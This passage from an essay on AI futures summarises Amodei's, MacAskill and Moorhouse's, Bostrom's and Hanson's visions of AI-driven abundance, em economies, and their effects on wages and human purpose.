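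A wage collapse in year three of a rapid takeoff would come long before growth had made it so cheap to compensate workers. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but the economy would lose more and more output. Governments could also reserve some jobs, such as judgeships, for people, or give everyone a share in the machines before wages fell.

### Hopeful visions and their conditions

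The best-known optimistic account from a company leader is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He thinks it could prevent or cure most infectious diseases and cancers, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hopes for better treatment of mental illness, faster economic growth in poor countries and stronger democracies.

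Amodei accepts that experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit the speed-up, so he expects roughly a tenfold acceleration rather than an instant transformation. His vision also depends on people keeping AI under control, democracies staying ahead of authoritarian rivals, and governments spreading the benefits. He is less confident about poverty and politics than about medicine. His medical forecast is the easiest to test, but slow trials are especially hard to avoid in medicine.

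MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar abundance, with perhaps thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person. They argue that such large gains should encourage cooperation, because most people would much prefer a guaranteed 80% of a vastly richer world to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. But leaders would have to understand this in time and trust one another to keep the bargain.

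Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that people have met all these conditions and asks what they would do next. In his "solved world", technology is as advanced as it can be and society is well governed. People would not need to work, and many other efforts would lose their practical purpose. A pill could replace exercise, a machine could be a better parent than a human, and people could change their own minds to enjoy anything. Bostrom thinks life could still contain pleasure, rich experiences, traditions and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also take on artificial goals, as players do in a game. He does not predict that this world will arrive, but his question would matter even in a much less perfect one, because many people get their sense of purpose from being needed.

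### *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of a future that is neither a utopia nor the end of humanity. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them on computers before anyone builds human-level AI another way. These emulations, or "ems", think and feel much like the people they came from, but their owners can copy them and run them faster.

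Employers would copy the most productive ems in huge numbers, so most would descend from perhaps a few hundred people. Competition between copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware needed to run them. Many ems would work most of the time, and some would exist only for a few hours to complete a task. A typical em might think about a thousand times as fast as a person. Ems would live in virtual worlds run by computers packed into a few dense cities. Their economy might double every month or so.

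Ordinary people would have to retire because they could not compete with ems. Those who owned land or shares could become rich as the em economy grew, while those without property would depend on insurance or charity. Hanson guesses that the era might last only a year or two. In two years, monthly doublings would increase output about 17 million-fold, and an em running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience 2,000 years.

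Whether this would be a good future depends on whether ems are conscious and what their lives are like. Hanson thinks they could find life worthwhile despite low wages and long hours. The era might contain far more happiness than all of history before it if he is right, or far more suffering if he is wrong. Most people alive today would have little influence on which of these happens.

Hanson's starting assumption now looks unlikely, because language models have advanced much faster than brain emulation. Much of his economic reasoning would still apply to any AI that could replace workers. When companies can copy a worker cheaply, competition drives that worker's pay towards the cost of running another copy, and people who do the same work have to accept similar pay. But some of his social predictions depend on ems having human minds. A language model does not need a virtual home or a retirement,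 and it may not mind being switched off after an hour's work.
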